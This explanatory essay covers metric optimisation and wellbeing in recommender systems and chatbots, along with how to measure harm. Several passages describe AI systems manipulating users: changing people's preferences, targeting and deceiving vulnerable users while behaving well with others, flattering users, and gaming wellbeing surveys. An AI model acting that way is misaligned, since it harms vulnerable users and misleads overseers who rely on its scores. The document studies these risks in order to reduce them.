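Up to the midpoint, the company is right to be pleased, because revenue and engagement quality start out scarce and gains in them are worth more than the diversity and community wellbeing they displace. After that, each further gain in the objective displaces more value than it adds. In the paper's own simulation, total value also rose and then fell below its starting level, whichever two of the four attributes the designer chose for the objective.

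More generally, a theorem shows that if the optimisation settles on a final state, everything the objective omits ends at its lowest possible level. If that level is low enough, the total value to people falls below any chosen threshold. The result requires that everything people value is subject to a shared limit, that the optimiser never stops early, and that trades stop being worthwhile once they become extreme enough, so that no amount of revenue makes up for the loss of everything else.

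The shared limit is the theorem's assumption most open to doubt. An honest answer can also be useful, and a feed can sometimes become more diverse without becoming less engaging. Companies also change their objectives when things go wrong, as OpenAI did within days in April 2025. But the theorem doesn't depend on a company being greedy or choosing a bad metric. Optimising a sensible metric can improve users' lives for a year and start to harm them in the second, even if the formula stays the same.

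### Impulses and considered preferences

Clicks and time spent might be safe to optimise if people always chose what was good for them. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare a platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of crisps. The guest may want more, or may hope the host will move the bowl. A host who sees only how much people eat can't tell which, though wanting more would be a safer guess if the bowl had held salad.

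Their model gives each user an impulsive side and a considered side. After each video, impulse carries the user straight on to the next with probability p. If it doesn't, the considered side decides whether to stay. Each video is worth v while the user still wants to watch, and after each one there is a probability q that the user wants another. The same time spent elsewhere would be worth 1 per video. On average,

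session length = 1 ÷ (1 − q) + p ÷ (1 − p)

net benefit = (v − 1) ÷ (1 − q) − p ÷ (1 − p)

The first term in each line covers the videos the user wanted. The second covers the extra videos, which lengthen the session and only waste the user's time. A user who expects a negative benefit doesn't visit. The figures below are invented and use v = 2.

| Videos on the platform | Chance of still wanting more (q) | Pull of impulse (p) | Videos per session | Net benefit |
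|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Harder to stop watching | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| Harder still | 0.8 | 0.9 | None | 0 |

Making the videos interesting for longer would double both session length and benefit. Making them harder to stop watching would lengthen sessions by nearly as much but cut the benefit by four-fifths. If p rose to about 0.83, sessions would also reach ten videos, and users would gain nothing. If p rose any further, users would quit abruptly, after months in which the metric had only gone up.

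The most engaging content can differ from the most beneficial even when people aren't acting on impulse. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the two differ, the most engaging content either has a stronger pull on impulse or keeps people wanting more for longer while giving them less per item. An example of the second is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough, even if no viewer feels addicted.

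The company in this model wants only to make users happy, but it goes wrong because it assumes that people want whatever they do. Removing advertising therefore wouldn't solve the problem. The model defines what is good for users by their considered preferences, which is debatable. Someone may plan an early night, stay up watching comedy with a friend and be right not to regret it. The model also assumes that users can predict how long they will stay. If they underestimate this, they may keep visiting even though it leaves them worse off, and the company would never see the sudden departure that might have warned it.

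### Systems that change what people want

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that each user's considered preferences stay the same. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models situations in which an AI system can change the preferences people use to judge it.

In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob, who doesn't want to see them. The first exposure scores −100, because Bob still judges it by his original views. It also turns him into a believer, so his sincere reaction to each later exposure scores +100. The total is zero after two exposures and +100 after three, so any system that plans at least three steps ahead and maximises the sum of these scores will convert him.

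Planning over a shorter period would protect Bob but would not solve the problem in general. Clickbait gets clicks immediately and loses users' trust later, so a system that plans only one step ahead will choose it, while one that plans further ahead may avoid it. Developers who count satisfaction over a longer period remove some bad incentives and create others.

Another response is to specify which of a person's preferences should count. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to do this and find a serious weakness in each.

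| Whose judgement counts | Why it appeals | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The person at each moment | They are the one having the experience | The system converts Bob |
| The person at the end | People often judge better in hindsight | The system can ignore any earlier objection |
| The person at the start | There seems to be no reason to change them | The system holds people to views they would have outgrown |
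| Every version of the person | No version is worse off than without the system | The system may be allowed to do nothing |

In 2025, OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which partly resembles using the person's judgement at the end. This helps with praise that soon becomes annoying, but not with the Claude users who had come to believe in a conspiracy and still rated the conversations well.

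Influence can be good, since people pay teachers and therapists to change them. Bob's numbers could equally describe a child who hates piano practice and later loves to play. Carroll and colleagues point out that people's intuitions about such a case change with the story, even when the mathematics is the same. Someone therefore has to judge which changes are legitimate, because a formula can't. A company can still find out how much change it is causing. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) describes a way to estimate such shifts before release and penalise the unwanted ones. The method worked with simulated users.

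A system may also learn to influence only some people. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) describes language models trained on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving well towards everyone else. Such a model can look harmless in a random sample of conversations because 98% of them are harmless. Real users may be harder to identify or manipulate, so the experiment doesn't show how often such manipulation happens in practice.

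### Six warning signs

These models and the seven cases suggest six things to check before making a metric an objective.

| Warning sign | Example | The metric is safer when |
|---|---|---|
| Shared resources: raising the metric uses up something wellbeing needs | Picking speed and careful lifting | The two don't compete, or each helps the other |
| Cheap routes: something is easier than helping people | Flattery; farewells that hold people back | Helping people is the easiest way to score well |
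| Delay: harm comes after the measurement | Overwork that leads to burnout | Users can judge the result almost at once |
| Averaging: many small gains hide a few large losses | Users with signs of psychosis in an A/B test | Effects are similar for everyone, or the company checks those most at risk separately |
| Exit: people who are harmed drop out of the figures | Injured workers who leave | The company follows up those who leave |
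| Influence over the judge: the system changes the people who rate it | Users who come to believe something false | The standard of success lies outside the system's reach |

Optimising a metric can itself cause harm when the metric and wellbeing compete for the same resources, when it is easier to raise the metric than to improve wellbeing, or when the system can influence the people it measures. Delayed effects, averaging across people and the departure of harmed users mainly stop a company from noticing the harm, and so let it continue. A metric deserves most suspicion when at least one condition from each group applies.

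A system rewarded for an intermediate step towards a goal can end up staying at that step. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a system that can either collect a small reward repeatedly at an intermediate stage, or reach the final goal for a large reward and then spend a long time earning little. If reaching the final goal is rare enough, even a small reward for the intermediate stage keeps the system there. A dating app that maximised messages sent would have the same problem, because couples who meet and get on no longer need the app to talk.

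Averages can mislead even when nobody's score falls. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (2017), a paper on medical trials, describes a treatment that harms some patients through a separate effect, even though it worsens nobody's test result and a better result harms nobody. A chatbot update might leave every user's rating the same or higher while making a few users more isolated. Separate ratings for vulnerable users wouldn't reveal this, so a company would need to measure isolation directly.

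### When a metric is safe enough

Medical researchers have studied when a substitute measure can be trusted. They often measure a drug's effect on a surrogate, such as a blood test result, because waiting for illness or death takes years. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) defines the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves the surrogate and a better surrogate improves health, yet the treatment makes health worse. This can happen even when the surrogate and health are strongly correlated.

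*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions that together do rule it out. Applied to a product update and a measure of wellbeing, they are:

- among users of each version, those with a higher metric tend to have higher wellbeing;
- the update shifts the whole distribution of the metric upwards, or at least shifts no part of it down;
- among users with the same value of the metric, those with the update are at least as well off as those without it.

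A survey can check the first condition, and A/B tests can check the second. The third fails most often in the seven cases. Two pickers may both handle 300 items an hour, one through skill and the other through fear of dismissal. Two users may both spend half an hour with a chatbot, one because it is useful and the other because it keeps prolonging the conversation when they try to leave. Checking this condition requires a measure of wellbeing for both groups, and a company that already had one would need the metric less. It could still check a sample once and then rely on the metric for similar updates.

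The strength of optimisation also matters. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that an incomplete objective can bring steady improvement if it includes whatever is most valuable at the margin, the optimiser wastes nothing, and people revise the objective before conditions change much. In their recommender example, the company would have to stop or switch objectives at the midpoint. The system must change the world slowly enough for people to notice and respond, and feeds that companies retrain every day may change it too quickly.

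Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, reach a similar conclusion about far more powerful AI systems. They study fixed objectives that score outcomes and contain much less information than a full account of what people want. Under their conditions, simple or random behaviour is safe, extremely capable pursuit of the objective is catastrophic, and suitably limiting capability produces valuable results. Present-day feeds and chatbots are far less capable than the systems in the catastrophic case, but the result gives reason to doubt that a metric which worked well with a weak optimiser will work better with a strong one.

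Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising engagement comes close to maximising benefit if none of the content has a strong pull on users and every item is worth about the same. A library of recipes or bus timetables might meet these conditions, but a general video platform probably wouldn't.

### Autoplay on a video app

A team at a subscription video app might judge autoplay, which starts the next episode automatically, by hours watched. This metric has some value, because more hours can mean that people like the programmes. But late-night viewing can reduce sleep, and the team can raise hours watched much more cheaply by shortening the countdown between episodes than by making a better series. Viewers feel the effects of lost sleep the next morning, after the team has already counted the extra hours as a success.

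Average viewing time doesn't show who is watching, and an extra hour may be welcome to someone recovering from an operation but harmful to a student before an exam. Hours per subscriber also leaves out people who cancel because they can't control their viewing. Influence over the judge is the least worrying of the six problems here. Recommendations may shape people's tastes, but a countdown timer probably changes their habits more than their idea of a good evening.

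The same app could judge its search box by the share of searches in which viewers find and play the title they typed. Better search doesn't use up anything viewers need, and they know at once whether it worked. The easiest way to raise the figure is to return the right title. The team would still have to watch for cheats, such as automatically playing the top result and counting it as found, and for people who give up on searching. With those checks, the team could optimise this metric quite heavily. A good score would mean that people can find what they look for, but not necessarily that they are glad they watched it.

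Autoplay isn't bad for every programme either. Someone following a cookery course may want the next lesson to start by itself while their hands are covered in flour. In the model of impulse and considered preference, break reminders also help some viewers and harm others. Suppose a reminder replaces every tenth video, takes as long as a video and is worth nothing in itself. For the viewers in the earlier table who found it hard to stop, sessions would fall from nine items to about eight, and net benefit would rise from 1 to about 1.9. For viewers who felt no pull, net benefit would fall from 5 to about 4.4. A team that looked only at hours watched would reject the reminder for the first group, although it would make them better off.

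## Indicators of wellbeing that do not depend on the metric

A team that wants to know whether autoplay harms viewers could ask them how well they slept. Their answers would be an independent indicator, meaning a measure of wellbeing that is neither the objective nor computed from it. An extra hour of viewing doesn't automatically improve reported sleep, so the answers can show a loss even when hours watched go up.

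A company needs an indicator of wellbeing that is separate from the AI system's objective. It also needs to record the indicator for each person, because an average can hide a few large losses and leave out people who have quit. The indicator should respond within days or weeks, while the company can still withdraw a change. It should also be hard for the system to raise the indicator without making anyone better off. No measure does well on all of these criteria, so a company has to combine several with different weaknesses.

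### Questions about life, mood and distress

The OECD, an organisation of mostly high-income countries, advises national statistical offices on how to ask people about their lives. Its *Core and extended survey modules* (2025) recommends three core questions, which take about a minute to answer. People rate from 0 to 10 how satisfied they are with life as a whole these days, how worthwhile the things they do are, and how much pain they have felt over the past week. For surveys with room for only one question, the OECD recommends the one on life satisfaction.

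Life satisfaction isn't tied to any product, and a chatbot can't easily raise it with a compliment. But it changes slowly, and work, health and family probably affect it far more than an app does. People can also adapt to hardship. The economist Amartya Sen argued that after years of it, they may learn to expect little and report being content. Someone who has long had no close friends might rate their life 7 out of 10, and a chatbot that helps keep them isolated would look harmless.

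Random assignment accounts for adaptation that happened before a trial, since it affects both groups, but not for adaptation to the product during the trial. A company should therefore also record facts such as how many hours people sleep or how many friends they see, because these numbers can stay low even after people have stopped minding.

People in different countries also use answer scales differently, although the OECD concludes that their answers are still informative. The OECD's *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025) reports that people give higher ratings by phone than in person, and usually lower ones online. A company that compared its own online survey with a national phone survey could therefore wrongly conclude that its users were worse off than the public.

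Comparing randomly assigned groups within one country, using the same survey, avoids most of these problems. But if a product weakened something a community values and the survey didn't ask about it, even a perfect experiment would not detect the loss. The OECD warns that surveys of minority communities can put too much weight on individual achievement and too little on spirituality or connection to land.

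Mood responds to change faster than life satisfaction does. The OECD's questions ask how happy, worried, calm and sad people felt yesterday. Yesterday may have been unusual for any one person, so the OECD considers these questions unsuitable for surveys of fewer than 2,000 people. In a review for the OECD, Kudrna, Nanomi Arachchige and colleagues found strong evidence for the validity of questions about loneliness, pain, meaning and joy, and recommended asking about short, recent periods.

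Mood is also easy to influence. A flattering reply just before a survey may lift it for an hour. The OECD advises against putting wellbeing questions straight after anything that stirs strong feelings, which rules out a pop-up at the end of an emotional conversation. A survey sent the next day, outside the app, would be a fairer test.

The PHQ-4 screens for distress with four questions about anxiety and depression over the past two weeks, each scored from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"). Someone who felt down on more than half the days (2) and lost interest in things on several days (1) scores 3 on the two depression questions, which is enough to count as at risk but is not a diagnosis. The WHO-5 instead asks about good states, such as feeling calm and waking up rested, and gives a score from 0 to 100.

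Distress and loneliness scales are probably the best starting point for a chatbot company. Scores can change within weeks, and a loneliness scale detected the effect of a two-week break from AI when a general measure of emotional state did not. The scales' biggest weakness is that people in crisis may not answer them.

### Capability, regret, sleep and self-set limits

A company that uses AI at work could measure how capable its employees feel. The OECD suggests asking how far people agree that "most days I get a sense of accomplishment from what I do". But people can feel more capable while losing skill. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026), a research review by Google staff, cites studies in which AI gave learners a false sense of competence. It also cites a year-long study of cancer specialists whose early productivity gains came with a gradual loss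 of expertise. Having employees occasionally do a task without AI would show whether their confidence and skill were moving together.

Delayed regret is a suitable indicator for personal advice. Anderson and colleagues propose following up days or weeks after a conversation to ask about regret, clarity and progress towards goals. By then, someone who sent an angry letter to a sister knows how she took it. However, people who have come to believe something false may regret nothing, like the Claude users who still believed in conspiracies. Others regret good decisions, as when someone in their first month of looking for a new job wishes they had stayed in a bad one they were right to leave.

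Injury records and sleep measurements are harder to change with words than people's reports of how they feel. A chatbot can persuade someone that they are well rested, but a wristband will still record that they slept only five hours. Serious injuries are rare, though, so a study needs many people to detect a change, and employers can influence which injuries are recorded.

Bodily measures also raise the strongest privacy objections. In *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, Morrin (2026) proposes that people donate their chatbot transcripts and that researchers link these to outcomes such as hospital admissions and medication changes. This would require consent, separate storage of names and strict limits on access. A university or health service could hold the data more safely than the chatbot company, which could use it to market products to people who sleep badly.

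A company can also look at choices that people make on reflection. If a viewer decides on Sunday afternoon to stop watching at ten each night, watching past ten is evidence of a problem by the viewer's own standard. This largely answers the charge of paternalism, since the viewer decides how much is too much. But perhaps few people will set limits, and a company can make its figures look better by suggesting generous ones, such as a default of six hours a day, which almost nobody will exceed.

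The table gives rough judgements of these indicators. A company can record all of them for each person and keep all but the last largely separate from its usage data.

| Indicator | How soon it can change | How easily a system could raise it without helping anyone |
|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction | Months | Not easily |
| Yesterday's mood | A day | Easily, with a well-timed compliment |
| Depression, anxiety and loneliness | Weeks | With some effort |
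| Felt capability | Weeks or months | Easily, with praise |
| Delayed regret | Weeks | By convincing people that the advice was right |
| Sleep and injuries | A night for sleep, often years for injuries | Not easily, unless someone controls the records |
| Keeping to self-set limits | Days | Easily, with generous defaults |

### How many people a test needs

A single product usually has a small effect on a whole life, so a test of it needs many people. For two groups of equal size, the number is

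people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

Here d is the size of the effect in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% level, which limits false alarms to one in 20. The 0.84 comes from requiring 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. For an effect of 0.05, slightly less than the benefit of leaving Facebook for six weeks, the calculation is 2 × 7.84 ÷ 0.0025, or about 6,300 people.

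| Effect in standard deviations | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | About 400 |
| 0.10 | About 1,600 |
| 0.05 | About 6,300 |
| 0.02 | About 39,000 |

Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people. With 500 people in each group, a test has about a 12% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations. If a company reports no significant change in wellbeing from a test of that size, the result is weak evidence that wellbeing stayed the same.

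Large companies have enough users for two groups of 6,300, which together are less than 0.002% of the 800 million people who used ChatGPT each week in late 2025. Getting answers is harder. If 28% reply, about the share who answered Anthropic's second survey, the company has to contact 22,500 people per group to get 6,300 answers. Asking everyone the same questions before the change cuts the number of answers needed by about half if people's scores before and after have a correlation of 0.7.

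Effects on vulnerable groups are harder to detect. A company sampling users at random would need answers from about 630,000 people in each comparison group to detect the same effect among people who make up 1% of users. It would do better to recruit volunteers directly from the vulnerable group, with their consent.

Companies also test far more changes than they could survey people about. In *Evaluating for the Long Term*, Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) report that platforms with over ten million monthly users each run from 10,000 to more than 100,000 experiments a year. At 12,600 people per experiment, even 10,000 experiments would require 126 million completed surveys. Most experiments also last between three days and three months, which is too short to measure many of the outcomes that matter. A company could survey people about its few largest changes and, for the rest, look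 for an early signal that predicts the later outcome.

### Replacing a long-term outcome with an early signal

Medical researchers have a strict standard for such signals. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, proposed that a surrogate should capture the whole relationship between a treatment and the true outcome. Once researchers know a patient's surrogate result, knowing which treatment the patient received should tell them nothing more about the outcome:

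P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate)

A chatbot company could run one long experiment to test whether people's feeling of being supported after one week can stand in for their life satisfaction after six months, as in the invented example below.

| Felt supported after one week | Life satisfaction at six months, old version | Life satisfaction at six months, new version |
|---|---|---|
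| No | 6.0 | 5.7 |
| Yes | 7.0 | 6.7 |

People who feel supported are more satisfied with life under both versions. The new version raises the share of people who feel supported from 50% to 60%, but average life satisfaction falls from 6.5 to 6.3 because the new version harms people in a way the early question doesn't detect. Prentice's criterion requires the two figures in each row to be equal, and here they differ by 0.3.

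*Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, a guide for medical researchers, still calls Prentice's criteria conceptually important but says they have limited use in practice. One difficulty is that checking them requires a trial that follows people to the final outcome, which the surrogate was supposed to make unnecessary. A small trial may also miss a real difference. Even equal rows could mislead, because people who feel supported only by the new version may differ from those who would have felt supported by either.

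A surrogate index combines several early signals into a prediction of a long-term outcome. Researchers build the predictive model from data on past users, then compare its average prediction for the two groups in a new experiment. In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019) applied this method to a job training programme in California. Employment in the first six quarters was enough to estimate the programme's effect on average employment over nine years, and the estimate was more precise than one from the full nine years of data.

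According to *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026), the method assumes that the new experiment assigned people fairly, that the treatment affects the outcome only through the early signals, and that those signals predict the outcome in the experiment as they did in the past data. In the chatbot example, an index built from the old version's users would predict that life satisfaction rises from 6.5 to 6.6, but life satisfaction fell to 6.3.

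Past data can also mislead when something else affects both the signal and the outcome. For example, people with a lot of free time use an app heavily both this week and next year, so a model may overstate how much an extra visit now adds to later use. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that this kind of confounding can make a change look good for short-term engagement when it lowers long-term retention. Sigerson and colleagues describe a 21-month advertising experiment at Pandora, a music service. Several methods that relied on ordinary user data gave biased estimates of the advertising's long-term effect, and some of the estimates were in the wrong direction.

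Trusting a surrogate has led to deaths in medicine. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes how regulators approved a drug because it reduced irregular heartbeats, which often precede death from heart disease. In a later trial of two such drugs, encainide and flecainide, 7.7% of patients taking them died within about ten months, compared with 3.0% of those on a placebo.

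Results from technology companies are more reassuring. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared predictions from the first 14 days of 200 A/B tests at Netflix with the results after 63 days. The two led to the same conclusion about 95% of the time. The predictions never favoured a version that turned out to be significantly worse, but they missed 35% of the real improvements.

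These figures somewhat overstate how well early signals predict long-term outcomes. About 79% of the 63-day comparisons showed no significant effect, so a rule that always predicted "no effect" would have been right about as often. The long-term outcome was also the daily average of the same metric, over a period that included the first 14 days. Predicting loneliness from ratings is harder than predicting two months of a metric from its first two weeks.

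Sigerson and colleagues drew on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities, most of whom thought that effects rarely change direction over time. The exceptions often involved the quality of content. When Facebook removed some of its quality controls, including those against clickbait, for a random group of users, those users were more active after a month but less active after two years. When YouTube ranked trashy videos lower, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than that of users who still got the old ranking.

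A company can also make a good early signal less reliable by trying to raise it. One participant said that use after seven days may predict use after 60 days, for example. A team that sends everyone a notification on the seventh day will raise seven-day use without necessarily changing 60-day use. Sigerson and colleagues therefore advise using experiments, where possible, to find signals, and applying each signal only to similar changes. They conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long experiment.

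The platforms in both studies were predicting business results, so neither study shows how well early signals would predict loneliness or sleep. To find out, a company would first have to run long experiments that measured those outcomes. It might need separate experiments for changes in a chatbot's tone and for notifications.

### Evaluation, guardrail or reward

A company can simply report an indicator, let it block a release, or train a system to raise it.

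| Use | What happens after a bad result | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation only | The company learns about the harm | Managers ignore it |
| Guardrail metric | The company holds back the change | Teams try again until a version passes |
| Part of the reward | Training discourages whatever scored badly | The system learns to change people's answers instead of their lives |

Using an indicator only for evaluation puts the least optimization pressure on it, so the results are the easiest to trust. It also avoids most of the paternalism objection, because learning that users have become lonelier doesn't restrict what anyone can do. But findings with no consequences are easy to set aside, as OpenAI did with its testers' doubts in April 2025.

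A company can use a wellbeing indicator as a guardrail that blocks harmful versions of a product, but repeated attempts make it more likely that one will pass. A test with 80% power to detect a 0.05 standard deviation drop in wellbeing will miss one in five versions that cause a drop of that size. If a team submits five such versions, there is a 67% chance that at least one will pass. The company can reduce this risk by testing each new attempt on more people and by keeping a second indicator that the team doesn't see. It should also require evidence that any loss is smaller than a set limit, rather than accept a small test that detected no loss.

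A system rewarded for users' answers to a wellbeing survey may learn to change those answers without improving wellbeing. A chatbot trained to reduce users' reported loneliness could encourage someone to join a choir, or it could tell them, shortly before the survey, how close they and the chatbot have become. The choir might take months to help, or not help at all, whereas the remark could change the answer the same day. The training process receives only the answer, so it rewards both approaches in the same way and will tend to favour whichever lowers reported loneliness more often.

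If an AI system is trained to raise scores on a wellbeing survey, the survey becomes another satisfaction signal. Its questions are about the user's life instead of the product, but the system still influences the person who answers them. Validation by psychologists doesn't prevent this, because they tested the questions on people whom no AI system was being trained to persuade.

Asking several weeks later makes such tricks harder, but gives the developer much less to train on. If a user has had 12 conversations of 20 replies each, one answer has to serve as the verdict on 240 replies. Anderson and colleagues describe three ways round this, in order of cost:

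- scoring each reply for behaviour that psychologists link to wellbeing, such as keeping emotional support separate from agreement;
- training a model to predict from part of a conversation how things will turn out;
- comparing whole conversations by the regret or clarity that people report afterwards.

The cheaper methods rely on proxies again, so a developer would have to keep checking them against what happened to people. Anderson and colleagues rightly want to use follow-ups first for evaluation, and for training only where researchers have validated them. A developer who trains on one indicator should keep others out of training, for example by rewarding low regret and using sleep and loneliness only as checks.

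In all three uses, companies evaluate themselves. A company that chooses the questions, runs the survey and decides what to publish can drop an unwelcome result, as Meta did with its 2020 test, according to a court filing. This would be harder if the company published the indicator, the sample size and the release limit in advance, and gave outside researchers the final say over the analysis. The Facebook and Instagram deactivation study shows that a large company can accept outside researchers having that final say.

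### Why separate scores are better than one total

The OECD distinguishes how people judge their lives, how they feel, and whether their lives seem worthwhile and under their control. It recommends measuring all three and doesn't assume that they add up to a whole. It also asks how satisfied people are with areas of life such as health, relationships, achievements and time for enjoyable things. An AI assistant for work might raise satisfaction in some of these areas and lower it in others.

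| Area of life | Change in average satisfaction (0 to 10) |
|---|---|
| Achievements | +0.4 |
| Time for enjoyable things | +0.2 |
| Health | −0.1 |
| Personal relationships | −0.5 |
| Average of the four | 0.0 |

A manager who saw only the average would conclude that the assistant had no effect, when its users are getting more done but losing touch with people. Some may accept that trade-off and others may hate it. If the average were used as a reward, every gain in achievement would fully offset an equal loss in relationships. A company has no good basis for setting that weighting for everyone, particularly in cultures that value the two differently. Welfare Quality's scientists faced a similar problem when they combined the scores of dairy herds.

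Separate scores can also be more sensitive than a combined one. Averaging loneliness with emotional state, for example, would have diluted the measured effect of the two-week break from AI.

Testing several scores produces more false alarms than testing one. If a company tests five unrelated scores at the 5% level and nothing has changed, there is about a 23% chance that at least one will appear to have changed. Testing each at the 1% level lowers that chance to about 5%, but raises the number of people needed per group from 6,300 to about 9,300. Naming in advance the two or three scores that can block a release, and treating the others as prompts for further study, would require fewer people.

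An average alone is not enough for any of these scores. The OECD recommends also reporting the share of people who rate their life satisfaction at 4 or below. That share can rise while the average stays the same.

### Proposals and benchmarks

In 2020 the engineering association IEEE published IEEE 7010, a recommended procedure for assessing how AI affects wellbeing. Developers consult users and other affected people, choose indicators from areas such as health, community and work, collect data and revise the system. The procedure covers far more of life than a product dashboard does, but developers can follow it and still choose weak indicators or run too small a study.

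In the same year Jonathan Stray, a researcher on recommender systems, proposed that companies involve the affected community in choosing a measure of its wellbeing, then use that measure to evaluate managers, algorithms or both. Stray based this on changes that Facebook and YouTube had already made, not on a new experiment. Involving the community answers part of the objection about culture, since local people can name what an imported questionnaire leaves out. It also addresses harms that individual surveys tend to miss, such as the pressure on students to join TikTok because everyone else has.

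More recent benchmarks test the AI model itself. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (2025) scores models on seven areas, including relationships, health, finances, and faith and spirituality. None of the models reached the target of 90 in every area. The target and the list of areas are value judgements, and some users would reject a chatbot's help with faith. A high score also wouldn't show that users were flourishing, just as the fact that people followed GPT-4o's advice didn't show that they felt better.

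Most mental health benchmarks score one reply or a handful, according to Morrin, although people usually get into trouble over days or weeks. Newer ones cover longer conversations. Psychosis-bench runs 12-turn scenarios and records when a model begins to confirm a delusion. SIM-VAIL combines five kinds of vulnerability, such as depression or mania, with six aims, such as avoiding a problem or having a belief confirmed, in conversations of up to ten turns. In a 40-turn test by OpenAI, the August 2025 version of GPT-5 gave fewer acceptable replies about suicide and self-harm as conversations grew longer, while the October version was more stable.

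Developers can run such tests before release without putting anyone at risk, which they cannot do with user surveys. But fixed tests lose their value once developers train on them. Morrin adds that two people can write similar messages in very different states of mind. Morrin therefore wants researchers to ask people after a conversation how certain they feel, whether they would consider contrary evidence and how strongly they want to continue. Researchers would also find out how those people sleep that night.

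Two papers from 2026 call for broader changes in how developers train AI. In one, Laukkonen and colleagues, who include staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, want developers to promote human flourishing as well as avoid harm. They say benchmarks for good outcomes are only beginning to emerge. On paternalism, they distinguish guidance that users have agreed to from goals that a company imposes. Someone who asks a chatbot for help drinking less, unlike someone who asks for a cocktail recipe, has agreed to some unwelcome advice about alcohol.

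Denton and colleagues concentrate on slow effects, which they group under thinking, relationships, emotions, and identity and agency. They also criticise recommender systems that measure "long-term value" by retention. They review other people's research and do not test a training method. They acknowledge that any such method would face an obstacle, because studies that follow people for months are hard to run on a large scale and a change in someone's life is difficult to trace to one behaviour of one model.

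Anderson and colleagues make the most specific proposal, though they haven't tested it. They want every major provider to offer at least one optional mode trained and judged on long-term wellbeing. Users would choose whether the chatbot carries out requests, thinks a problem through with them or challenges them as a coach would. When coaching, the chatbot would briefly explain its objections, and users could overrule it or switch modes. Because the mode is optional, people who want quick answers could still get them.

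Anderson and colleagues accept that letting people choose doesn't fully remove paternalism, because labels and defaults still steer them. Choice also leaves a gap in protection, because someone who wants a chatbot to confirm a delusion is unlikely to switch on a mode that challenges them. Providers would therefore still need safeguards in the ordinary mode.

Comparing people who choose an optional coaching mode with those who don't can also mislead, because those who choose it may already be more determined to change and might have done well without it. A provider could avoid this by offering the mode to a random half of users and comparing everyone who got the offer with everyone who did not. If one in ten accepted and gained 0.2 standard deviations, the average gain across everyone offered the mode would be 0.02 standard deviations. To detect that, the provider would need answers from about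 39,000 people in each group.
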